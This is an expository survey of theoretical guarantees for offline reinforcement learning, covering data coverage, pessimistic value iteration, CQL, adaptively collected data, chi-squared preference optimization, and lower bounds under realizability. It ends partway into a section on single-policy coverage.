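# Robustness guarantees for deep reinforcement learning when data collection is loosely specified

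## What a guarantee assumes about how the data was collected

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to make a series of decisions from numerical rewards. Researchers have proved many guarantees that the learned behaviour will be good, but nearly all of them assume that the training data was collected in a particular way. In practice, the data often comes from hospital files, machine logs or datasets that a company bought, and the people who produced it weren't trying to meet those assumptions.

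### States, actions and values

Theorists usually model the problem as a Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state s, and the agent (the decision-maker) takes an action a and receives a reward r. The environment then moves to a new state s′, with a probability that depends only on s and a, not on earlier history. For a robot arm, the state could be the angles and speeds of the joints, and the action a set of motor torques.

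A policy π maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Its return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is below 1. J(π) is the expected return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

The action-value function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. It equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value at the next step. Starting from any guess at Q, the Bellman update uses this relation to replace each value with the average of r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action π takes in s′. Each exact update reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to the true values. To search for the best policy, the update uses the highest-valued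 action in s′ instead of the one π takes.

A table can hold the values for a few hundred states, but no table is large enough when the states are camera images. In that case, a neural network takes the state and action as input and outputs an estimated value. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are close to the update targets on the available data. The convergence argument for tables does not apply to neural networks, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists assuming that it does as one of the field's practical pitfalls.

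### Learning from a log

An online learner repeatedly acts, observes the result and improves its policy, while an offline learner has only a fixed dataset and cannot interact with the environment. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) explain that the offline setting is appealing when patients, students or customers are part of the environment, because accurate simulators are hard to build and an online learner's early experiments would affect real people.

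An offline dataset consists of n transitions (s, a, r, s′). The behaviour policy, or collector, is whatever chose the actions: a person, a controller, an earlier model or a mixture of these. The data distribution μ(s, a) is how often each state-action pair occurs in the process that produced the dataset. For a policy π that nobody has run yet, the visit frequency d^π(s, a) is the share of time it would spend at each pair, with later steps discounted. The coverage ratio C_π is the largest value of d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all pairs. It equals 1 when the data matches the policy exactly, and it is infinite when the policy would do something the collector never does.

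Suppose a log contains 1,000 records from an environment with one state and two actions, with all rewards between 0 and 1. Action A appears 990 times with an average reward of 0.6, and action B appears 10 times with an average reward of 0.9. If the collector chooses actions in these proportions, μ(A) is 0.99 and μ(B) is 0.01. The policy "always A" then has a coverage ratio of about 1.01, and "always B" has a ratio of 100.

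Some theorems require a small ratio for every policy under consideration (all-policy coverage), others only for one good policy (single-policy coverage). All-policy coverage can be unattainable. Jiang and Xie describe an environment shaped like a branching tree, where each path is a separate policy. With two actions and 20 steps there are about a million paths, and for any dataset, some path has a coverage ratio of at least a million. A user normally can't calculate the ratio either, because d^π depends on how the environment responds, which the user does not know.

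Two more conditions concern the functions that the learner can represent. Realizability means that the function class contains the true value function. Bellman completeness means that applying one exact Bellman update to any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class. For example, suppose there are two states, each with a single action and no reward. The first state leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. Let the class contain only functions that give the second state twice the value of the first, (θ, 2θ). The true values are both zero, so realizability holds with θ = 0. But a Bellman update of (1, 2) gives both states the value 2γ, and no function in the class has equal non-zero values, so completeness fails.

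Suppose half the data comes from each state. The best least-squares fit to the updated values then turns θ into 1.2γθ. With γ at 0.99, the estimates grow by about 19% a round, and after 100 rounds they are some 30 million times too large. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1996 that such divergence can happen even with infinite data and exact fitting, a result that Jiang and Xie restate. The proportions of the data cause the divergence here, not poor coverage, since the ratio is below 2. If the log visited the two states as often as the chain does when started in the first state, the same procedure would shrink θ towards zero.

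A larger network may not solve the problem. Che (2025) points out in *A Tutorial* that adding functions to a class preserves realizability but can break completeness, because the update of a new function may fall outside the class. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) describes completeness as unlikely to hold in practice. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that realizability and completeness together are not enough if the data covers only the best policy and the class is only required to contain the optimal value function.

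### The assumptions about collection

Standard results combine some or all of the following assumptions about the data itself. Ordinary sources of data break every one of them.

- Independent draws from a fixed distribution. Successive steps of one episode already depend on each other, and theorists mostly ignore this for simplicity. Collectors who change their behaviour as they go are a bigger problem. Madhow, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, give the example of self-driving cars, where humans intervene and engineers keep revising the policy.
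- Coverage. If a hospital gives every patient with a certain diagnosis the same drug, its records hold nothing about the alternatives.
- Unaltered records. A company that buys driving logs, or scrapes game replays from a public site, cannot easily tell whether someone edited a few of them first.
- A recorded state that contains everything the collector used. A doctor may prescribe partly on the strength of a conversation that never enters the file, which makes the conversation a hidden confounder if it also bears on the outcome.
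- An unchanged environment. A warehouse robot's log from spring describes grippers that have worn down by autumn. Methods for this case plan for the worst member of an uncertainty set, a collection of environments near the recorded one.
- Known action probabilities. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) works with historic logs whose behaviour policy is unknown and could be any combination of manual operation and supervisory control.
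- Correct rewards. In language-model training, a verifier marks each rollout, a complete answer that the model samples, as right or wrong. A verifier that expects "0.5" may reject "1/2".

Action probabilities matter because of importance sampling, the simplest way to estimate a new policy's return from old data. The method multiplies each recorded return by the ratio π(a | s)/π_D(a | s) at every step, where π_D is the behaviour policy, and then averages the results. This average is correct in expectation without any value function. But because the ratios multiply, small errors compound. If the recorded probabilities are 10% too low at each of 20 steps, the weight comes out about eight times too large. Even with exact probabilities, the method can need a very large number of episodes. Suppose the collector tossed a fair coin between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always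 takes one fixed sequence of actions. Only about one episode in a million matches that sequence, and it carries a weight of about a million. Methods based on value functions avoid this multiplication, so most of the theory assumes coverage of states and actions rather than coverage of whole episodes.

Independence is easier to do without, at least when the states are few enough to count. Madhow and colleagues allow each episode's behaviour policy to depend on all earlier episodes. One repair they describe is to keep only the first N records of every state-action pair, where N is the number of records for the least-recorded pair. The remaining transitions are then independent, given N. In the two-action log, this repair would discard 980 of the 990 records of A. Their own error bounds use each pair's actual count and discard nothing. They also found that if an adaptive collector explores well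 only on average, every estimation method has a case in which its estimate is off by more than 1/2 with probability above 1/4.

Whole episodes can also be more useful than separate transitions. Che lists a setting in which the function class contains every policy's value function and the data covers every policy. No algorithm can solve all such tasks with a practical amount of data unless the sampling meets a further condition, and it is sufficient for the data to consist of complete episodes from a behaviour policy.

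### Shortfalls, certificates and measurements

Most theorems about offline learning bound a shortfall, the amount by which the learned policy π̂ can fall below a comparison policy π_c. A typical bound in Jiang and Xie, under all-policy coverage and Bellman completeness, has the form

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max/(1 − γ) × √( C · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n ).

Here V_max is the largest possible return, C the largest coverage ratio of any candidate policy, |F| and |Π| the numbers of candidate value functions and policies, and δ the probability that the bound fails. The sign ≲ omits a constant factor. If C is 100 times larger, the same bound requires 100 times as much data. With γ at 0.99, C at 1 and the logarithm at 20, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 10 points out of 100 takes about 20 million records, even if the omitted constant is 1. Such bounds are more useful for showing what the error depends on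 than for predicting how a particular network will perform.

A certificate is a computed number that bounds how one trained policy, or one training procedure, can behave under a stated class of changes. On the two-action log, the rule "choose the action with the higher average" selects B. Altering any two rewards can lower B's average to 0.7 at worst, which is still higher than A's, so the choice of B is certified against two alterations, although four can always reverse it. The certificate holds without any assumption about coverage or independence, but it does not show whether B is a good action.

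To measure robustness, a tester runs the finished policy under chosen disturbances and records the return. In the two-action problem, this could mean taking action B another thousand times. The result does not depend on how the training data was collected, but it holds only for the conditions the tester tried.

### Why the higher average is unsafe

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, gives the margin of error for each action's average reward in the two-action log. With 95% probability, an average of n rewards lies within √(ln 40/(2n)) of the true mean. The margin for A is 0.04, which puts its true mean between about 0.56 and 0.64. The margin for B is 0.43, which puts its true mean between about 0.47 and 1. Choosing B may therefore earn as much as 0.17 less reward per decision, on average, than choosing A.

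B might still be a good bet. If rewards are either 0 or 1 and every success rate for B was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that B's true rate is below 0.6 is about 3%. But always choosing the action with the highest average is unreliable, for two reasons. First, collectors often avoid an action for good reason, so treating every success rate as equally plausible is too generous. Second, real problems have many rare actions, and taking the maximum over noisy estimates favours those that err upwards. With 100 rare actions, each with a true success rate of 0.5 and ten records, the chance that at least one shows an average of 0.9 or more is about 66%, and the rule will pick it over A. The usual remedy is to subtract from each estimate a penalty that grows as the number of records falls.

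Repeated decisions enlarge the error. Suppose the single state returns to itself after each action, γ is 0.99, and B's true mean is 0.5. Bellman updates on the recorded averages then converge to a value of 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90 for B, although the true return is 50 for always choosing B and about 60 for always choosing A. The estimate for A is also too high, at 0.6 + 0.99 × 90 = 89.7, because the update assumes a switch to B at the next step. A already has 990 good records, and more would not help because the error comes from the ten unlucky records of B.

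In this example a table holds the values, and every action has at least some data. With a neural network and continuous actions, such as torques, most actions have none. The network still outputs a value for each, extrapolated from its fit elsewhere, and the update takes the maximum over these values. *SMAC* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which an overestimate for an unseen action produces a target that is too high, and the policy shifts further towards that action. Training on the inflated target also changes the values of other states and actions, because they share the same weights. An online learner would try the action, receive the poor reward and correct the estimate, but an offline learner collects no new data.

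Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) demonstrated the effect on a simulated one-legged robot in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They trained a standard deep algorithm, DDPG, on three kinds of data: a varied log of a million steps with heavy random noise in the actions, the growing log of another DDPG agent that was learning at the same time, and a million steps from an expert. In all three cases, the offline agent did markedly worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The second case is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same records, but only one chose the actions. With the expert's data, the offline agent soon abandoned the expert's actions for others whose value its network overestimated.

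Better coverage solves only part of the problem. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion transitions for each of four hard simulated robot tasks, a thousand times the usual amount, and took care that the data covered what a good policy needs. None of the four standard offline methods they tried solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the hardest. Enlarging the network to 591 million parameters, which they tried with one method, did not fix these failures. To find the cause, they built an artificial combination lock, in which the agent must choose correctly between two actions in each of hundreds or thousands of consecutive states. A wrong choice returns it to the start. They compared ordinary one-step updates with 64-step updates, which make the chain of updates between the goal and the start 64 times shorter. One-step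 performance fell faster as the lock grew longer. Both versions had the same true values to learn, which suggests that the difference came from errors that accumulate from one update to the next.

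## Pessimistic learning from partial data

Pessimism, the usual remedy for overestimated rare actions, means judging each action by its lowest plausible value given the data. Online learners often do the reverse. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they add a bonus to uncertain estimates, which sends the agent where it has the most to learn. An offline learner can't explore those places, so it subtracts a penalty instead.

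### Subtracting a margin of error

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a proof. Their pessimistic value iteration handles episodes of a fixed length H. It begins at the last step, where no later rewards remain, and works backwards. At each step it does the following:

1. For every state-action pair, estimate the value as the average of r + V̂(s′) over the matching records. V̂(s′) is the value of the next state, which the algorithm has already computed.
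2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a), which is larger for pairs with fewer records.
3. In each state, choose the action with the highest penalised value.
4. Use that penalised value as V̂(s) when moving to the preceding step.

The algorithm passes penalised values back, so a route loses value at each thinly recorded state it goes through. The proof requires the penalties to be valid, meaning that, with a stated probability such as 95%, every estimate lies within Γ(s, a) of the result of an exact update, for all state-action pairs and steps at once.

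For the two-action log, subtracting the Hoeffding margins of about 0.043 and 0.43 as penalties leaves A at about 0.56 and B at 0.47, so the learner picks A. Each margin holds with 95% probability, and both hold together with at least 90% probability. Margins that hold jointly with 95% probability are about 9% wider and lead to the same choice.

If B's average stayed at 0.9, 16 records would be enough for it to overtake A, but the log has only 10. If B's true mean is 0.9, the pessimistic learner gives up about 0.3 per decision.

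In the repeated version of the problem, where ordinary updates give both actions an estimated value of about 90, penalised updates converge to about 55.7 for A and 55.6 for B. The learner chooses A, and its estimate for A is now below the true value of about 60.

Only the rewards are uncertain in this example, because every action leads back to the same state. When the next state is uncertain too, the penalty must also cover errors in the average value of the next state. Hoeffding-style penalties scale with the full range of possible returns, which *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes as overly pessimistic. A Bernstein-style penalty instead depends mainly on how much r + V̂(s′) varies for the given action. Suppose returns can range from 0 to 100, but one action always leads to states worth between 59 and 61. The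 Hoeffding penalty is proportional to 100, while the main part of the Bernstein penalty is proportional to a standard deviation of at most 1.

### Why covering one good policy is enough

Suppose the penalties are valid, and let π_c be any comparison policy. Write Q̂(s, a) for the penalised value, r(s, a) for the expected reward, and E for the average over next states in the real environment. Each estimate was within Γ of the exact update, so after the subtraction it is too low by between 0 and 2Γ:

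r(s, a) + E[V̂(s′)] − 2Γ(s, a) ≤ Q̂(s, a) ≤ r(s, a) + E[V̂(s′)].

The upper limit implies that the estimated value at the start of the episode is a lower bound on J(π̂), where π̂ is the learned policy. This follows by backward induction. At the last step, Q̂ cannot exceed the true expected reward. If V̂ does not exceed the true value of π̂ at one step, it cannot exceed it at the step before either.

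The lower limit shows how far that estimate can fall below J(π_c). Since the learner takes the action with the highest Q̂, V̂(s) is at least the Q̂ of whatever action π_c would take. The gap between the true value of π_c and V̂ is then at most 2Γ for the current step, plus the average gap at the next state. Adding these up over the episode gives

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 × (expected sum of Γ along the path of π_c).

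Jin and colleagues state the result for the optimal policy, but the argument works for any π_c. The bound does not include penalties for actions that π_c never takes. In the two-action log, the learned policy falls short of "always A" by at most 0.086 per decision. The bound against "always B" is 0.86, which is almost no guarantee.

Valid penalties thus eliminate what Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation, an ordinary learner's tendency to favor actions that errors in its data make look better than they are. The uncertainty along the path of the optimal policy remains. For environments with a linear structure, Jin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this uncertainty, and that their algorithm is within factors of the dimension and episode length of the best possible.

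The bound is also related to the coverage ratio. If the penalty is c/√(number of records), a deterministic policy's average penalty at one step is at most about c√(SC/n), where S is the number of states, C is the policy's coverage ratio and n is the number of records for that step. In the two-action log, S is 1, n is 1,000 and c is 1.36, so this limit is about 0.043 for "always A", whose ratio is 1.01, and 0.43 for "always B", whose ratio is 100. Only the comparison policy's ratio matters, so single-policy coverage is sufficient. Neither the algorithm nor the proof uses the collector's action probabilities, because the penalties can be calculated from the counts alone.

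Counts are of little use when states rarely repeat. For that case, Jin and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known list of features φ(s, a). Their penalty is β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where β is a scale that the theorem prescribes up to a constant, and the matrix Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the records, plus a small constant. The penalty is large when φ points in a direction that few records share. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the formula reduces to β/√(count + 1). Che lists this linear setting among those solvable with single-policy coverage, though such coverage is not enough for every function class. A neural network learns its features during training, which the theorem does not cover.

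### Penalties for neural networks

Valid margins of error are hard to compute for a large network, so deep methods substitute quantities that are easier to obtain. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build the penalty into the training loss. Their method, CQL, minimises

α × ( average of log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) ) + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)².

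All three averages are taken over the dataset. The squared error is the ordinary training loss, which pulls Q towards the Bellman target r + γQ(s′, a′). The log-sum-exp term is a smooth version of the maximum over actions, so minimising it mainly lowers the values of the actions that Q currently rates highest. The subtracted average of Q raises the values of recorded actions. These two effects nearly cancel for a highly rated action that the collector usually took, but if the collector rarely took it, its value falls. The weight α sets how strongly the value is lowered.

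The effect is easiest to see in a table, using a variant of the loss that pushes down the actions of the policy π under evaluation. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α( π(a | s)/π_D(a | s) − 1 ),

where π_D is the behaviour policy. For "always B" on the two-action log, the deduction from B is 99α. For "always A", the deduction from A is only about 0.01α. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the deduction is α times the Pearson chi-squared divergence between π and π_D, as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. This divergence is zero when the two policies match, and it grows rapidly when π favours actions that the collector seldom took. Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the resulting estimate of a policy's value is, with high probability, a lower bound on its true value.

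CQL was tested on simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. With data from a single policy, CQL roughly matched the best earlier methods. With a mixture of random and expert data for a two-legged walker, it scored 91, while none of the earlier methods in the comparison scored above 3. CQL's value estimates were below the actual returns on all three tasks where the two were compared, whereas the alternatives tended to overestimate.

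Still, *Reducing Conservativeness* reports that CQL's performance on the walker and another simulated robot fell as the share of random data in the mixture rose. The chi-squared formula may explain this. If the expert's actions rarely coincide with random ones, the deduction for copying the expert is about α when the expert supplied half the records and about 9α when it supplied a tenth.

Other deep methods, such as BEAR and BRAC, regularise the policy instead of the values by keeping it close to an estimate of the behaviour policy. That estimate is hard to get right when the data comes from several sources, and both methods scored below 3 on the walker's random-expert mixture in Kumar and colleagues' comparison with CQL. CQL needs no such estimate but has a similar effect. Kumar and colleagues proved that, in the tabular case, it maximises the return in a model built from the data, minus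 a multiple of the chi-squared penalty.

A third approach trains an ensemble of value networks and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. The learner uses the lowest estimate, or subtracts a multiple of the spread. Networks with different starting weights should agree where data is plentiful and diverge elsewhere, but this is not guaranteed. If an ensemble of tables were fitted to the same ten records of B, every table would estimate 0.9. If the rewards are 0 or 1 and each table gets its own random resample of the log, the estimates for B have a standard deviation of about 0.09. The learner would then have to subtract almost four standard deviations from each action's average before A had the higher estimate. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, taking the minimum over an ensemble did not reliably prevent overestimation.

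### What a tuned weight loses

On the two-action log, the policy that maximises the recorded average reward minus α times the chi-squared divergence depends on α. It chooses B every time when α is 0.001, 16% of the time when α is 0.01, and about 2.5% of the time when α is 0.1. The log does not determine which of these policies is right.

Suppose the log is 100 times as long, with the same proportions and averages. B has 1,000 records, its Hoeffding margin shrinks to 0.043, and a learner with valid penalties switches to B. The chi-squared penalty depends on proportions rather than counts, so with the same α the policy doesn't change. In the theory of CQL, the required α falls as records accumulate, but it also depends on constants that describe the noise in the environment, which users rarely know. In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues tuned α automatically during training for the robot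 tasks and used fixed values for Atari games. Neither procedure establishes that α meets the theorem's condition.

Without that condition, the learned value is no longer a lower bound with a known probability. If α is too small, the overestimation returns, and if it is too large, the policy merely imitates the collector. Users could try several values of α and run the resulting policies to compare them, but this requires the interaction with the environment that offline learning is meant to avoid.

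### Collectors that learn as they go

The shortfall argument requires only valid penalties, so the records need not be independent or come from one fixed collector. Data collection is adaptive if each episode's behaviour policy may depend on all earlier episodes. Jin and colleagues let the collector choose actions in any way, even adversarially, which includes adaptive collection. Their only condition, which they call compliance, is that the reward and next state depend on the history only through the current state and action. A hidden confounder would violate this condition.

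Adaptive collection biases simple averages. Suppose action B gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a collector tries it once. If the reward is 0, the collector never tries B again, and if the reward is 1, it continues for thousands of rounds. The recorded average for B is 0 half the time and near 0.5 otherwise, so its expected value is about 0.25 rather than 0.5. The margin of error still protects the learner, because the Hoeffding margin for a single record is above 1, which more than covers the error of 0.5.

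Madhow and colleagues make this precise by imagining a machine with a separate tape for each state-action pair, on which independent outcomes are already printed. The collector decides how far to read each tape but cannot change what is on it. A margin that holds for every possible stopping point therefore holds for the actual one. In the two-action log, allowing for every count up to 1,000 widens the Hoeffding margins by a moderate amount, about 70%.

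This method bounds the error in estimating the value of a given policy from adaptive data. The bound's main term sums, over the state-action pairs along the policy's own path, the standard deviation of the next state's value divided by the square root of the pair's count in the data. If the environment is deterministic, this term vanishes and the error falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. In the worst case, the bound is looser than the best possible by a factor of √H for episodes of H steps, or 10 for episodes of 100 steps. It requires that every pair very probably receives a minimum share of the records, and it covers only problems small enough to represent in a table.

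Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theory of adaptive data to general classes of value functions. They avoid subtracting a penalty at every pair, which they consider needlessly aggressive, and analyse three alternatives:

- Version-space methods keep all the value functions that fit the data well, and judge a policy by the lowest starting value among them.
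- Regularised methods add a term to the training loss that favours low values at the start of the episode.
- Posterior sampling draws a value function at random from those that the data makes likely, after tilting the odds towards low values.

For all three methods, the shortfall from any comparison policy decreases as 1/√K, where K is the number of episodes, and depends on how well the data covers that policy. An earlier analysis of regularised methods had given only K^(−1/3). With the faster rate, cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many episodes instead of 1,000 times. The function class must still approximately satisfy a form of Bellman completeness, as well as realizability for every policy the algorithm might produce. Adaptive collection is therefore a smaller obstacle for these methods than the choice of function class.

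Adaptive data collection can leave very uneven data, because a collector that learns as it goes gradually stops trying actions that look poor. Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, study this for environments whose transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known components. They measure coverage by how much information the data provides, per episode, about the least-explored combination of weights. This quantity can shrink towards zero as an adaptively collected dataset grows.

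One of Zhang and Sinclair's examples is UCB1, a standard algorithm that always picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate. If two actions' mean rewards differ by 0.1, UCB1 with their settings would try the worse action roughly 2,500 times in a million rounds, but only about 3,600 times in 100 million. The coverage ratio of the policy that always takes the worse action therefore rises from about 400 to about 27,000. The closer the two actions are in value, the longer UCB1 keeps exploring both, and the more slowly coverage shrinks.

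This concentration is harmless, or even helpful, to a pessimistic learner if the collector settled on a good policy, but it is dangerous if the policy was bad. Zhan, Ren and colleagues (2021) note in *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* that a collector may rely on a wrong model of the rewards, or may have run its experiment to answer a different question. The dataset then holds many records of bad actions and few of good ones.

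Zhan and colleagues also derived a limit for one-step decisions. If the collector gives every action a probability of at least g_t in round t, the expected shortfall of any learning method after T rounds is, in the worst case, at least of the order of 1/√(g_1 + … + g_T). If g_t is 1/√t, halving this limit takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times for a fixed collector. If g_t is 1/t², the sum never exceeds 1.65, so a neglected action may receive fewer than two records on average, however long the collection lasts, and no amount of data can guarantee a near-optimal policy. Their method matches the limit up to logarithmic factors when g_t is known, but it weights records by their action probabilities, so the collector must have logged the probability of each action it chose.

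Pessimism may also be the wrong choice when the learner can later collect data in a somewhat different environment. The best policy for the old environment may be a poor one for the new, so it is not enough for the old data to cover that policy well. Zhang and Sinclair conclude from their analysis and simulations that extracting as much information as possible from the old data is better in this setting than processing it pessimistically.

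### Preference data for language models

Companies often train language models on fixed sets of human preferences. Each record contains a prompt x, two responses, and a person's choice between them. A reference model π_ref, usually an earlier version of the model being trained, generated both responses. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action a, and the language model is the policy. Theorists commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a hidden reward and the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards.

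The standard training objective is the estimated reward minus β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) over the policy's responses. The penalty is meant to keep the policy near responses whose reward estimates are reliable. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it is too weak. When the policy makes a response 1,000 times as likely as the reference model does, the log ratio is only 6.9.

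Chi-Squared Preference Optimization (χPO) modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO gives each response the score β log z, where z is the ratio π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x), and adjusts the policy so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones. χPO uses β(z + log z) instead, and clips extreme differences in score. The added z corresponds to a chi-squared penalty, the same kind that CQL produces. χPO keeps the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce some probabilities to zero, where the formula linking rewards to probabilities no longer holds.

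With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as before. With the χPO penalty, the limit is about 11 times.

The guarantee holds because the chi-squared penalty grows faster than the error in the reward estimate. Let C^π be the average of z over the responses of policy π, a milder measure of coverage than the largest ratio. If the reward estimate has a typical error of ε on the reference model's responses, its average error on the responses of π can grow to about ε√C^π, while the penalty grows like βC^π. The difference ε√C^π − βC^π is never more than ε²/(4β), so the net overestimate stays bounded however far the learned policy drifts. The KL penalty is at most β log C^π, which is smaller than ε√C^π when C^π is large.

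The remaining terms are the error for the comparison policy, about ε√C^(π_c), and the penalty βC^(π_c). With a suitable β, the total shortfall is proportional to √(C^(π_c)/n), where n is the number of preference pairs. This single-policy coverage guarantee has the same structure as the result of Jin and colleagues. In both cases, the penalty offsets the errors along the learned policy's own path, leaving only those of the comparison policy.

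Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses to one prompt. A safe response has reward 0.5, and the reference model gives it half the time. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of preference pairs, and one has reward 1 and the other 0. The fourth response also has reward 0. With n = 100, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and a learner may then guess wrongly which one is good. After a wrong guess with β at 0.1, DPO chooses the bad rare response about 60% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.30 below that of the safe response. χPO chooses it about 3% of the time and falls 0.03 short. Raising β to 0.22 would reduce DPO's shortfall to about 0.08, but Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which DPO fails at every value of β.

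They also trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. With the penalty weight β at 0.05, the win rates against a baseline after one pass through the data were 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO. After four passes, they were 48% for χPO and 38% for DPO. With β at 0.005, the win rates after four passes were 51.6% for χPO and 0.5% for DPO. The test covers one small model and one task, but the gap widened with weaker penalties and longer training, as the theory predicts.

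The bound in χPO's guarantee contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward, and this factor exceeds 20,000 when R is 5. The best β depends on C^(π_c), which the user does not know, and a β chosen without it gives a bound proportional to C^(π_c) rather than its square root. If no hidden reward underlies the preferences, a single-policy guarantee is impossible. Unlike pessimistic value iteration, χPO also requires a known collector. If a company buys preference data whose responses came from other models, the ratio to the company's own reference model no longer measures what the data covers.

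## What cannot be guaranteed even when a good policy is covered

A neural network that processes camera images has neither the useful counts nor the fixed features that pessimistic value iteration relies on. It has to generalise from recorded images to new ones, and how it does so depends on the class of functions it can represent. Theorists have constructed environments in which no algorithm can find a good policy from a practical number of records, even with good coverage and a class that contains the true value function.

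### Why a correct function class is not enough

In ordinary prediction, a learner can pick the function with the smallest average squared error. With enough data, this will be the true function if the class contains it. A learner estimating values can't do this because the log doesn't contain the true values. It can only compare its estimate f(s, a) with r + γf(s′), where f(s′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state.

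Suppose a state leads with equal probability to one of two others, which give rewards of 0 and 100 and then end the episode. Without discounting, the true values are 50, 0 and 100. If half the records come from the first state, the average squared mismatch between a state's value and the observed reward plus the next state's value is 1,250 for the true function, because 50 differs from both 0 and 100 by 50. The wrong values 50, 25 and 75 have an average of only 625, and they still score better with more data. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) shows that this average exceeds the squared Bellman error by γ² times the average variance of the next state's estimated value.

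If the log held several outcomes for the same state and action, the learner could estimate this variance and subtract it, but in a large state space the log rarely does. The learner can instead fit a second function to the targets r + γf(s′) and subtract that function's remaining error. This works only if the second function's class contains the exact Bellman update of f, which Bellman completeness ensures. Assuming completeness and coverage of every policy, Chen and Jiang prove a guarantee that does not depend on the number of states.

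They conjectured that realizability and all-policy coverage alone do not allow such a guarantee, but could not prove it. One obstacle was that a learner with a list of M possible environments needs a number of records proportional to log M, and log M is only about 14 for a million environments. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) then made the conjecture look less certain by showing that realizability is sufficient under a stronger form of coverage, in which no state is much more likely to follow any action, recorded or not, than to appear in the data.

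### Records of states that no policy reaches

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In their construction, action 1 in the start state leads to a known payoff, and action 2 leads to one of the "planted" states, a subset of the many middle states. No policy reaches the other middle states, but the log contains both kinds.

A planted state leads to state X (reward 1) with probability α and otherwise to state Y (reward 0). An unplanted state leads to state Z (reward α/β) with probability β and otherwise to Y. These rewards give all middle states the same value, so the value function does not distinguish planted states from unplanted ones.

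The environment belongs to one of two families. In the first, half the middle states are planted, α is 1/4 and β is 3/4. In the second, a quarter are planted, and α and β are both 1/2. In both families, X follows 1/8 of the recorded middle states, Z follows 3/8 and Y follows half. But action 2 is worth twice as much in the second family as in the first, and the payoff of action 1 lies halfway between action 2's two possible values. The reward at Z would identify the family, but the log does not record it. All-policy coverage does not require the log to include that reward, because no policy reaches Z.

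Repeated records of the same middle state would help, but they are rare when there are many states. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states, even though the function class has only two members and contains the value function of every policy, and no policy's coverage ratio exceeds 16. There are 2^100 possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. With that many states and γ at 0.99, any algorithm with 500 million records has an expected shortfall of at least 3 points out of 100 in some environment of the two families. An online learner could settle the question by trying action 2 a few dozen times.

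The construction avoids the log M obstacle because the number of possible planted sets is exponential in the number of states S, so log M is proportional to S. The construction also violates completeness. In an environment from the second family, one Bellman update of the first family's value function gives planted states three times the value of unplanted ones, so a complete class would need a separate function for every possible planted set.

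The log is misleading here because it includes middle states that action 2 cannot reach. Without them, estimating α would be easy. Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage, and they prove a second bound for data generated by policies in the same environment. For such data, the required number of records is at least on the order of the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1 − γ)), where C is the permitted coverage ratio. The middle term is 4 when C is 64 and about a million when C is 640, so this bound is weak when the coverage ratio is small.

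### A near-tie that costs a full point

Also assuming Bellman completeness restores the guarantee when the logged data cover every policy, but Liu and colleagues proved that it does not when the data cover only the best policy.

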